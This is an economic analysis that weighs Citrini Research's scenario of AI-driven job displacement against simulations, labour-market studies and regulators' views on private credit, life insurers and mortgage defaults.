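Chen also ran the model 2,000 times, drawing random values for all the parameters at once. In the median run, new tasks absorb the displaced workers and there is no crisis. In about 14% of runs, demand falls short by more than 30%. Chen compares this share with the chance of a major financial crisis in any given decade, and it happens to be close to the "10, 15 percent" that van Geelen gave the memo's scenario. The 14% isn't a forecast, because it depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the values. Wider ranges for the speed of AI progress would produce more shortfalls this large without any new evidence.

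The size of the shortfall is also hard to reconcile with Chen's other results. His extreme scenario, the worst he simulates separately, reduces consumption by 15–30%. If he measures the shortfall in a similar way, about one run in seven is even worse, which suggests that many of the draws combine very unfavourable values.

The simulations are more useful for showing what the outcome depends on. The speed of AI progress and the rate of reinstatement have the largest effects. In the rapid scenario, tripling the rate of reinstatement greatly reduces the fall in the labour share.

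### Excess automation, lower output and a spiral

Firms can automate too much without causing a recession. In the basic Falk–Tsoukalas model, they waste money on integration and workers lose income, but the sector produces as much as before.

A recession can also occur without a spiral. In Fornaro and Wolf's model of an AI slump, firms already automate every task that technology allows because machines are cheaper than workers, so the slump doesn't lead them to automate more. Fornaro and Wolf describe the same externality as Falk and Tsoukalas, in which each firm ignores the sales other firms lose when it automates. They add sticky wages and a central bank, which allow the lost demand to reduce output and not just prices.

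A spiral requires that the fall in output itself lowers the labour share again. The arithmetic of the previous section shows how strong this response must be. As before, workers spend 85 cents of each dollar and owners 35 cents, all other spending stays at 37, and the labour share starts at 56%. If the labour share drops by *x* percentage points, output eventually falls by

100*x* / (74 + *x*) per cent.

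The first percentage point lost from the labour share therefore reduces output by about 1.3%. If firms respond to lost output by automating more, the labour share falls further. Near the starting point, each round of losses is larger than the last only if a 1% loss of output lowers the labour share by more than about 0.74 points. The table shows where the economy ends up if AI initially lowers the labour share by one point.

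| Further fall in the labour share for each 1% of output lost | Final labour share | Total fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 points | 53% | 3.7% |
| 1 point | 26% | 29% |

A response of half a point makes the downturn almost three times as deep, though still brief. A response of one point turns a minor shock into a depression. Citrini's scenario requires a response close to the one in the last row, but neither Citrini's examples nor Chen's calibration establishes that firms react so strongly.

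The decline stops even in the last row. As workers' share of total income falls, each further point lost does less damage to spending. If workers lost all their pay, output would settle 43% below its starting level, provided that owners kept spending at the same rate and other spending held up. A larger fall would require another cause, such as a collapse in investment or lending.

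## Whether displaced workers find comparable work, and how fast AI is adopted

Unemployment in the memo stands at 10.2%, so about nine in ten people in the labour force still have jobs, and many of the displaced office workers must be among them. But they can't find work that pays as well as before. Citrini Research accepts that for two centuries new technology created more jobs than it destroyed, but argues that this happened because the new jobs needed people to do them, whereas AI keeps improving at the tasks displaced workers would move to. A programmer can't retrain to manage AI systems if AI can manage them too. The memo includes some new roles, such as prompt engineers and infrastructure technicians, but for each of them AI makes dozens of others obsolete, and the new ones pay a fraction as much. Driving provides only temporary work, because self-driving vehicles arrive soon afterwards.

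The argument overlooks that AI must be cheaper than a person, as well as good enough, to take over a job. Suppose a computer can earn $100 an hour drafting contracts or $20 an hour answering phones. As long as computers are scarce, their owners will use them for contracts and leave the phones to people, even if AI would answer them better. Economists call this comparative advantage. People keep the phone jobs, but those jobs pay at most $20 an hour, so a lawyer who takes one earns much less than before. Once there are enough computers for both kinds of work, pay for answering phones falls towards the cost of running a computer.

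### Bank tellers and cash machines

Citrini illustrates the old pattern with bank tellers. Cash machines reduced the cost of running a branch, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew for two decades. According to Econlife, cash machines increased from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, and tellers from 500,000 to 527,000. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), which draws on the same research by James Bessen, describes teller numbers more cautiously as steady or slightly up. A rise of 5% in 17 years was well below the growth of total US employment, so tellers became a smaller part of the workforce.

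Citrini leaves out the later decline in teller jobs. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to a little over 340,000, and job advertisements have dropped by almost two-thirds. The institute attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still went to the branch for everything else. Once they could bank on their phones, many no longer needed to go.

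The later decline supports Citrini's argument, because AI that does a whole job is more like the phone than the cash machine. But the number of tellers fell by only 2–3% a year. At that pace, a bank can shrink its staff largely by not replacing people who quit or retire.

### How new work could appear

Chen describes several ways AI could increase the demand for people. It could create new tasks, such as checking AI output, and make services like legal and financial advice cheap enough for people who could never afford them. Other work is hard to shift from people to AI because it is physical (construction, much of health care), regulated (aviation) or dependent on trust (childcare, therapy).

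Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, bases his argument mainly on the claim that cheaper services sell in larger volume. He cites the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 19th-century England that more efficient steam engines increased coal use because they made steam power worth using in more places. Flight argues that companies will likewise hire more software engineers if AI lets each engineer achieve more.

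How much more customers must buy depends on how much of the work AI does. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a will, and AI takes over five of them. If the firm then sells twice as many wills, its lawyers work as many hours as before. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work on each unit, sales must grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

to keep human hours constant. Sales must double if AI does half the work, and grow tenfold if it does 90%. If AI does everything, no increase is large enough. This is where the comparison with coal fails, since even an efficient steam engine burned some coal. Flight's argument is therefore strong for jobs that AI does in part and has no force for jobs that it does completely.

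Flight also looked at seven technological changes from roughly the past 50 years, each centred on one industry. On average, the industry's share of private-sector jobs rose while it adopted the technology. But an average of seven cases can hide large declines, and an industry can hire engineers while it lays off clerks. Flight also reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, job advertisements rose by 18% in software and accountancy and by 9% in customer service and in banking and finance, while advertisements overall fell by 4%. Advertisements are weaker evidence than hires, though. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

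*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites evidence consistent with both sides of the argument. Its literature summary reports that Johnston and Makridis found average gains in employment and total pay in sectors more exposed to AI, but declines where AI replaces workers more directly.

There is also a little evidence on Citrini's claim that AI destroys dozens of roles for each one it creates. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found one that did not exist before AI. These groups contain only about 40 and 75 people, respondents may be wrong about the cause, and a survey of workers could easily miss those who are still out of work. Still, the result is far from the ratio Citrini claims.

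### What displaced workers find today

Comparable work is hard to find even without mass displacement by AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 3.3 million Americans lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1% of them had work, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. Of those who had lost a full-time job and found another, only about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*.

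These figures imply that at most about a third of the displaced workers were back in full-time work at their old pay. Some had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, so the proportion will have risen since. AI probably had little to do with most of the job losses, 642,000 of which were in manufacturing.

Displaced workers may typically lose far less pay than the product manager in Citrini's memo, who loses 75%. Tech Newsday's *AI layoffs are leading to longer job searches and lower pay* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs analysis in which displaced workers took about a month longer to find a job and lost a little over 3% of their earnings. Some workers fare much worse than the average, especially older people. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* cites research on the 2007–2009 recession, in which job losers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage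 points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44.

### Why speed matters

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) quotes a 1930 passage in which John Maynard Keynes blamed the economic trouble of the time on "the growing pains of over-rapid changes". He thought efficiency was improving faster than the economy could find new uses for labour. On this view, how fast a technology eliminates jobs matters more than how many it eliminates in total.

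Suppose AI eliminates 6 million office jobs in total, and the economy can find comparable work for 500,000 displaced people a year.

| Time over which the jobs disappear | Jobs lost per year | Largest number of people waiting | Time until all have comparable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 200,000 | Almost none | 30 years |
| 10 years | 600,000 | 1 million | 12 years |
| 2 years | 3 million | 5 million | 12 years |

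In the first row, people find new work as quickly as they lose the old. In the last, 5 million are still waiting for new work after two years, and the unluckiest wait ten years more. The real contrast is greater, because over thirty years many of the people affected would retire anyway and students would choose other careers, while few can do either in two years. The rate at which people find new work, 500,000 a year, would also drop in the bad case, because millions of people with reduced incomes would buy less and employers would hire less.

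US employers hire far more people than this, but mostly to refill existing positions. They hired 5.3 million people in June 2026 alone, according to the *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026), but 5.3 million people also left their jobs that month. This turnover doesn't create additional jobs for people whose old ones have gone.

### S-shaped adoption

Flight expects displacement to be slow. In his February rebuttal for Citadel Securities, he argued that new technologies spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow and expensive at first, speeds up as costs fall, and slows again when the remaining users have less to gain. He said regulation and the cost of reorganising a company add to the delay. He also accused commentators of confusing AI's ability to improve itself with how fast businesses adopt it.

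An S-curve can be steep, though. Chen's stress test assumes one too. In his model, the share of automatable tasks that firms have actually automated is

0.8 / (1 + e^(−*κ*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *t* is time in years, *t*₀ is the midpoint of the curve and *κ* is its speed. The share approaches but never exceeds 80%. Chen sets *κ* at 2, and the table compares that with two slower curves.

| Speed *κ* | Time from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling | Share of automatable tasks automated in the fastest year |
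|---|---|---|
| 2 (Chen) | 2.2 years | 37% |
| 0.5 | 8.8 years | 10% |
| 0.2 | 22 years | 4% |

All three are S-curves, but the first is fast enough for Citrini's scenario, while the last is slow enough to give the economy a generation to adjust. Knowing that adoption follows an S-curve therefore does little to settle the dispute, which is about *κ*.

Flight argued that adoption was slow, citing a survey in which the share of people using AI at work every day looked stable as of February 2026. But that survey measures how many people work with AI. An AI agent that replaces someone needs no daily user, so agents could spread without changing the figure. Ahn and Carollo point to a Census Bureau survey that asks companies more directly how they use AI. More companies reported using it to assist workers than to fully automate tasks, which supports Flight.

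AI adoption that is gradual while the economy grows could also speed up sharply in a recession. In Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI*, the economist Gita Gopinath warned that a recession in the next few years could bring much larger job losses than the one after 2008, when many firms automated work instead of rehiring.

### The cost of computing

The other limit on AI adoption that Flight describes is the price of computing. If companies automate quickly, they need more chips, data centres and electricity, which drives up the cost of running AI. Where AI costs more than a worker, the company keeps the worker.

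He developed the argument in April, writing that computing needs grow with the square of a task's complexity. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step of a long task, an agent has to take account of its instructions and everything it has done so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole record each time, a 10-step task requires it to read 55,000 tokens and a 100-step task about 5 million, or about 92 times as many. AI providers can store earlier results and avoid much of the repetition, so costs needn't rise so steeply.

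Flight's main example is Uber, whose chief technology officer said by mid-April that the AI budget was "blown away already". Flight calculates that if Uber had used up a full year's budget by then, it was spending at about 3.5 times the planned rate. He takes this as a sign that AI is more expensive than companies expect. But it also suggests that people at Uber were using AI much more than managers had planned, which doesn't fit well with his February view that use at work was stable. The evidence is one remark from one company, and Uber may have responded by limiting use.

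The AI agent in Citrini's memo could become much more expensive and still cost less than the worker it replaces. It costs $200 a month and the product manager earns $15,000, so its cost would have to rise 75-fold to match her pay. At Uber's rate of overspending, the agent would cost $700 a month. Flight also mentions suggestions that future models could need several orders of magnitude more computing. A hundredfold increase at constant prices would raise the agent's cost to $20,000 a month and save her job. Chen assumes that the cost of AI falls by about 30% a year, which would take more than a decade to offset that increase.

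But a company can use a small, cheap model for routine work and save the expensive one for difficult tasks. The limit therefore protects jobs that would take a lot of computing to automate relative to what they pay, but does little for well-paid people with routine duties. Scarcity also encourages companies to build more computing capacity, and that investment was already growing quickly in 2026. Expensive computing is therefore more likely to slow displacement than to keep it small in the end. The memo's scenario covers barely two years, so a delay would matter a great deal.

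### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and measured changes from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

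Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

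The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Chen predicted that a hiring freeze would probably be the first sign of displacement and the hardest to detect, because people who are never hired don't file unemployment claims for those jobs. But a hiring freeze reduces spending much less than the layoffs in the memo would, because the people affected have small salaries or none, and workers with mortgages keep their salaries.

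AI may not be the only cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that Iscenko and Millet found job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. They also tested how much of the gap remains after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

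| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, but education explains about half of it, and the last figure is small enough to be due to chance. Exposed jobs mostly require a degree, so it is hard to tell whether AI or something else has reduced the demand for young graduates. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

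Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found that recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

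Both results can be right. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop, and so never be counted as unemployed, even though the work is hardly comparable.

### Job-finding and pay among all workers

Among workers of all ages, AI's effects on employment are small. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

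Ahn and Carollo, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied how easily people find new work, which bears more directly on Citrini's premise. They combined household surveys with data on vacancies and employers' demand for AI skills. Since language models arrived, the chance of finding a job has fallen more for workers in occupations and industries with high AI exposure and adoption than for others, while the chance of losing a job has changed by about the same amount for both groups. They estimate that this has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump, by about 0.2 percentage points. In Citrini's memo, unemployment rises by about 6 points. Ahn and Carollo stress that their estimate is very uncertain, and they see signs that job-finding has recently begun to recover among the most exposed workers.

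Studies disagree about whether the labor market is adjusting to AI through jobs or pay. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the adjustment in jobs and not in base pay, while Chen found slower wage growth in exposed occupations but no clear effect on employment. Chen's comparison of 22 occupation groups is weak because more than half of the wage gap already existed in 2015–2019. He thinks part of this earlier gap arose because exposed occupations tend to pay well, and the same dollar raise is a smaller percentage of a high salary. When he adjusts for 2019 pay, the gap for 2019–2023 shrinks from 6.5 to 4.2 points. His data also end in 2023, when most companies had barely begun to use generative AI.

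Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, used a larger sample and more recent data in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people did with Anthropic's model Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. A drop in junior hiring can't explain the slower wage growth, because hiring fewer beginners should raise an occupation's average pay.

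Even if their estimate is right, it contradicts an important part of Citrini's story. The losses were largest among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. They put the total at $28 billion a year, less than 0.1% of US GDP. In the memo, labor's share of GDP falls by ten percentage points, mostly because AI displaces well-paid workers.

### Coding at the AI laboratories

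Software development at the leading AI companies has changed far more than these studies suggest. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code themselves. Decrypt reported in October that AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

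In the memo, AI writes "essentially all code" by June 2028. Anthropic was close to that almost two years earlier, so Citrini's assumption about AI's abilities looks reasonable for programming. Anthropic also adopted the technology very quickly, but AI laboratories have the best access to it and more expertise than almost any other employer. The latest payroll data end in June 2026, so they wouldn't yet show how employment changes if other companies follow.

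Even then, the effect on jobs would depend on how much more software those companies want. If AI writes 90% of the code, a company has to produce ten times as much code for its programmers to write as much as before. Anthropic has increased its output by far more than that. An insurer that wanted only twice as much code would need a fifth of the programmer hours it used to spend writing it, and its programmers' jobs would depend on how much directing and reviewing remained.

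## How lost income could spread to loans and mortgages

A company that can write its own software with AI has less reason to rent it from a supplier, and many software suppliers carry heavy debts. Citrini Research's memo describes two ways lost income could harm the financial system. In the first, software firms and middlemen lose revenue and default on private credit, and the losses spread to life insurers. In the second, well-paid people lose the salaries that banks relied on when granting their mortgages.

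### Lost fees and the customers who keep them

Citrini expects AI to hurt businesses that depend on fees and customers' inertia. In the memo, AI agents compare insurers at every renewal, so insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums they used to earn from people who renewed without comparing prices. The agents also cancel forgotten subscriptions and pay with stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar) to avoid card fees of 2–3%.

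Chen divides a middleman's profit margin into two parts. One pays for a real service. The other, which he calls friction, exists only because customers find it tedious to compare offers or switch. As AI improves, friction shrinks towards zero and the rest remains. His rough estimates for seven US industries are below.

| Industry | Yearly revenue | Part of margin due to friction | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
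| Management consulting | $330 billion | 50–70% | High |
| Software sold per user | $300 billion | 60–80% | High |
| Travel booking | $60 billion | 60–80% | High |
| Card payments | $120 billion | 40–60% | Moderate |
| Financial advice | $120 billion | 30–50% | Moderate |
| Legal services | $370 billion | 30–50% | Low to moderate |
| Insurance broking | $50 billion | 40–50% | Low to moderate |

The three most exposed industries take in $690 billion a year, about 2% of GDP. If their margins averaged 20% of revenue and 70% of that disappeared, they would lose about $97 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. Licensing rules protect lawyers and financial advisers, and multiyear contracts would delay software firms' losses.

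Customers may also save less than the full card fee by switching to stablecoins. On a $100 purchase, a shop might pay a card fee of $2.50. By Chen's estimates, about $1 of this goes back to the cardholder as rewards and 30 cents covers fraud. With stablecoins, converting from dollars and back costs between 50 cents and $1.50, and the shop or the customer has to cover fraud losses. Together, the shop and customer would save at most 70 cents and might lose 30 cents.

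When card, delivery and estate-agent fees fall, somebody keeps the saving, just as Barro's house buyers keep what estate agents lose. These savings therefore offset some of the spending that laid-off workers cut.

Debt still makes such a transfer dangerous. Suppose a software company has sales of $100 million, running costs of $75 million and interest payments of $20 million. Its customers negotiate a 10% discount, so they gain the $10 million that the company loses. But the company now has only $15 million to cover $20 million of interest. Its lenders may face a loss even though total income hasn't changed.

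### The Zendesk loan

Private credit funds often lend to companies that private equity firms have bought. In a leveraged buyout, the buyer borrows much of the price, and the purchased company has to repay the debt. Citrini's main example is Zendesk, which sells customer service software.

The Zendesk buyout in the scenario is a real one. By Citrini's account, the private equity firms Hellman & Friedman and Permira bought the company for $10.2 billion in 2022, with $5 billion from lenders led by Blackstone. The lenders based the loan on annual recurring revenue, the subscription income that a company expects its customers to renew each year. Citrini also mentions a multiple of about 25 times earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which could describe the debt or the purchase price. Either way, the lenders needed Zendesk to grow. If the multiple describes the debt, Zendesk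 earned about $200 million a year by this measure, and an interest rate of 4% would have used up all of it. If it describes the purchase price, Zendesk earned about $400 million, and a rate of 8% would have done the same.

In the memo's fictional scenario, AI agents solve customers' problems without creating the support tickets that Zendesk manages, and Zendesk breaks the terms of its loan in September 2027. Its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar, a loss of $2.1 billion. Fund managers had slowly lowered the reported value of their software holdings to 85 cents, while the share prices of similar listed companies implied about 50. Such gaps can occur in reality because, as Chen notes, private credit funds usually value their holdings with models and report the values 60 to 90 days late.

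### How large the software losses could be

Citrini puts private credit at more than $2.5 trillion, close to Chen's global figure. US companies owed about $1.4 trillion in private credit in the second half of 2025, or 10% of their total debt, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026). Software was the largest sector in private credit portfolios, but the Federal Reserve gave no percentage. In the memo, executives at three large fund managers put software at 7–13% of their assets.

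Suppose every software loan fell to 58 cents on the dollar. If software made up 13% of US private credit, lenders would lose $76 billion. If it made up a third, they would lose $196 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP. Losses of this size would hurt, but they are too small to cause a crash like the one in the memo unless something amplifies them.

The European Central Bank (ECB) compared the US private credit market with the subprime mortgage market, which was at the root of the 2008 crisis. Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble* reports that US private credit stood at $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, against $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) in 2006. But private credit was only 4.7% of GDP, while subprime mortgages were more than 10% in 2006, when the economy was smaller.

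Many of the borrowers were weak before AI threatened their revenue. More than 40% of companies with private loans had negative cash flow from operations at the end of 2024, according to the IMF, as reported in PYMNTS's *IMF Warns of Vulnerabilities in the Private Lending Industry*. Chen therefore treats AI as a possible trigger, not as the cause of the fragility. It is an unusual trigger because it could hit many borrowers at once, including some that looked unrelated.

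In the memo, investors can't rush to withdraw their money because they have committed it for seven to ten years, but funds with about a fifth of private credit's net assets now let investors withdraw at intervals, usually every quarter. Withdrawal requests surged in early 2026, partly because investors feared that AI would disrupt software companies, and most managers limited withdrawals to 5% of the fund per quarter. The ten largest funds of the main type had enough cash and bank credit to meet withdrawals at that rate for at least three quarters. The Federal Reserve called the risk "limited and manageable" but warned that riskier borrowers might find loans harder to get. Funds were still capping withdrawals in November, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news article on the Federal Reserve's next report.

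### From private loans to life insurers

In Citrini's scenario, life insurance amplifies the losses. Several private credit managers have bought life insurers. Apollo bought Athene, for example, and KKR bought Global Atlantic. The insurers sell annuities, which customers pay for in advance in return for an income later. The parent company invests part of that money in loans it has arranged itself.

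Annuity customers can't start a run the way bank depositors can, but regulators can force an insurer to act. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and owes its customers $92 billion, which leaves $8 billion of capital. Regulators require at least $6 billion. If the insurer holds $5 billion of software loans and they fall to 58 cents on the dollar, its capital drops to $5.9 billion. In the memo, regulators respond to such losses by demanding more capital against private loans. If they raise the requirement to $7 billion, the insurer is $1.1 billion short. It must find new capital or sell risky assets, possibly while other insurers are selling the same ones.

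In the memo, nobody can tell who bears the losses. The insurers have passed risks to affiliates in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which hold less capital against the same assets and have their own outside investors.

Some of this matches what regulators see. The Federal Reserve reported in May that life insurers had steadily bought more risky and hard-to-sell assets over the past decade, which helped private credit grow. The largest life insurers' assets were also high relative to their capital by historical standards. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in October that private credit did not currently seem to be adding to risks in the financial system, but that regulators needed more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

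The ECB has simulated a severe shock to private credit worldwide. Euro-area insurers could lose about 4% of their assets and pension funds 5–6%, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. A 4% loss would halve the capital of the insurer in the example. Banks would lose little, because borrowers must repay them first. According to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*, the direct losses were limited, and the ECB expected more damage from falling prices of other loans, bonds and shares.

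*Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper from PDI, which advocates giving workers more company shares, estimates larger losses. Even in its mildest scenario, US insurers lose 5–7% of their $9 trillion in assets. That scenario has no net job losses, but about 16 million people move into insecure work, and share prices fall by 20–25% after workers lose about $160 billion in pay, or 0.5% of GDP. This is a very strong market reaction to a small loss of income, so the estimate of insurers' losses may also be too high.

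In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), the economist Jason Furman explained why losses might spread less than in 2008. He was considering a collapse of the AI boom, but his point about debt also applies to software loans. The funds that make many private loans have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of their investors' money. A fund with $200 of loans could therefore lose $100 before its own lenders lost anything. In 2007, some firms that held risky mortgage securities had so little capital that a fall of about 3% in their assets could wipe it out. Furman's comparison is less reassuring about life insurers, which have far less capital per dollar of assets than private loan funds do.

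### Mortgages granted on lost salaries

Banks grant mortgages assuming that borrowers will earn roughly the same income for up to 30 years. Citrini imagines borrowers with credit scores of 780, deposits of 20% and verified salaries. Their loans were sound when the banks made them, unlike many of those behind the 2008 crisis, but the borrowers then lose their income because of AI. At first they keep paying by cutting other spending, running down their retirement savings and borrowing against their homes.

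In the memo, house prices in June 2028 are down 11% from a year earlier in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. More borrowers there are missing payments, but Citrini says this isn't yet a full mortgage crisis.

US households owed $13.8 trillion on mortgages at the end of 2025, or 23% of the $59.6 trillion that the country's homes were worth, according to the Federal Reserve. People with a mortgage owed a larger share of their home's value on average, because the total includes homes owned outright, but very few owed more than their home was worth.

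This equity, the difference between a home's value and the debt on it, protects lenders. Suppose a couple buys a $750,000 house with a 20% deposit and a $600,000 loan. If the price fell by 11%, to $667,500, and they sold, they would have about $627,000 after selling costs of 6%. They could repay the bank in full but would lose most of their deposit. After a second fall of 11%, the house would be worth less than the original loan.

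Recent buyers with small deposits have less protection, and the Federal Reserve saw some distress among them in May, especially among those with government-backed loans. Most of these buyers are unlike the borrowers in the memo, who put down 20%.

If homeowners' equity runs out, the mortgage market is still a much larger danger than US private credit, because it is ten times the size. A 2% loss on mortgages would cost lenders $276 billion, more than private credit lenders would lose if a third of their loans were to software companies and worth 58 cents on the dollar.

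### Chen's default calculation

Chen calculates how fast the risk of default rises as income falls. In his model, a borrower defaults when income drops below debt payments. The probability is

Φ(−ln *r* / *σ*),

where *r* is income divided by debt payments, *σ* measures how much income varies, and Φ is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below the number in brackets. He assumes that *r* is 1.5 and *σ* is 0.20. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, and dividing it by 0.20 gives 2.03. A draw falls that far below the average about 2% of the time, so the default risk is 2%.

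If the borrower permanently loses 20% of income, *r* falls to 1.2 and the risk rises to 18%. If the loss is 30%, *r* falls to 1.05 and the risk rises to 40%. The risk rises faster as the loss grows because income gets closer to the payments.

The model ignores savings and home equity, so a borrower with a year's pay in the bank defaults as soon as income falls short, and nobody sells a house to repay the loan. But the model also leaves out living costs, which makes it understate the risk of default. When *r* is 1.05, debt payments take 95% of income, yet the model still gives the borrower a 60% chance of avoiding default.

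The starting ratio matters even more. At a ratio of 1.5, debt payments take two-thirds of income, so Citrini's product manager would have been paying $10,000 of her $15,000 monthly salary. Few lenders would consider such a borrower safe. According to Furman, US households spend 11% of their income on debt payments on average, down from 16% around the financial crisis. That average includes people without debts, so the table uses a higher share, a third of income, for the second borrower and leaves the rest of Chen's formula unchanged.

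| Permanent loss of income | Default risk if payments start at two-thirds of income | Default risk if payments start at one-third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 40% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 92% | 2% |
| 75% | Almost 100% | 92% |

The second borrower can lose half their income before reaching the risk at which Chen's borrower starts. Moderate pay cuts would therefore cause few defaults among people with ordinary mortgages. After a loss like the product manager's 75%, most of them could not make their payments from their own income and would need savings, a partner's salary or a sale of the house. The number of mortgages that fail depends mainly on how many people lose nearly all their pay.

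Chen adds that higher default risk for individual borrowers becomes a systemic crisis only under three conditions:

- the income losses last
- many borrowers in the same occupations or places suffer them together
- borrowers can't refinance or renegotiate their loans

The memo's scenario meets the first two by assumption, but the third is less certain. In the memo, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, which would normally make refinancing cheaper. A bank is unlikely to offer a new loan to someone without a salary, but it could extend the existing loan or temporarily accept lower payments.

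A city can have a severe housing crisis without bringing down the national housing market. Chen cites Detroit, where house prices fell by 40% and foreclosures tripled as car manufacturing collapsed in the 2000s, and Houston, where prices fell by 30% in the oil bust of the 1980s and many savings banks failed afterward. AI could do more damage if it cut salaries in many cities at once.

### What regulators say about AI as a trigger

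Financial regulators take the danger of AI seriously, but they mostly worry about something other than the events in Citrini's scenario. In the Federal Reserve's autumn 2026 survey, 87% of market professionals named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring, according to 赵 (2026) in *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*. The spring figure represents only ten of 20 respondents. The autumn respondents worried mainly about high share prices, AI-driven cyberattacks and the complicated financing of AI, 樊 reported.

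The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that markets could fall if AI adoption disappoints. That month, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that AI companies had more than $3 trillion of obligations outside their balance sheets, and that investors might struggle to identify who would bear the losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to businesses involved in the AI buildout, including private credit funds (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026).

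In Citrini's scenario, AI succeeds, and the first lenders to lose money are those that financed the companies AI replaces. Lenders to data centres would do well at first, though they would be the first to suffer if AI disappointed. Evidence that an AI bust would hurt lenders is therefore weak support for Citrini's scenario.

Regulators have commented on parts of Citrini's trigger. In May, the Federal Reserve linked withdrawals from private credit funds to fears about software, and some of its survey respondents thought AI might weaken the job market. In a June speech, a Federal Reserve official warned that AI could destroy jobs before it created new ones, but found no conclusive evidence that this had begun. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed private credit among growing weaknesses that might be less urgent than government debt.

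### Whether the spiral needs a financial crisis

In the memo, the recession begins before the first software loans default, and mortgages become a serious concern only in 2028. The displacement spiral can therefore start without a financial crisis, which fits Citrini's description of the financial problems as "accelerants".

A crisis could make the recession much deeper, though. In the earlier example of a ten-point fall in the labour share, output settled at about 88 because investment and other non-consumer spending stayed at 37. If lenders cut credit and this spending fell to 35, output would settle near 83:

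0.58 × 83.3 + 35 = 83.3.

Losing 2 units of investment would reduce output by almost 5.

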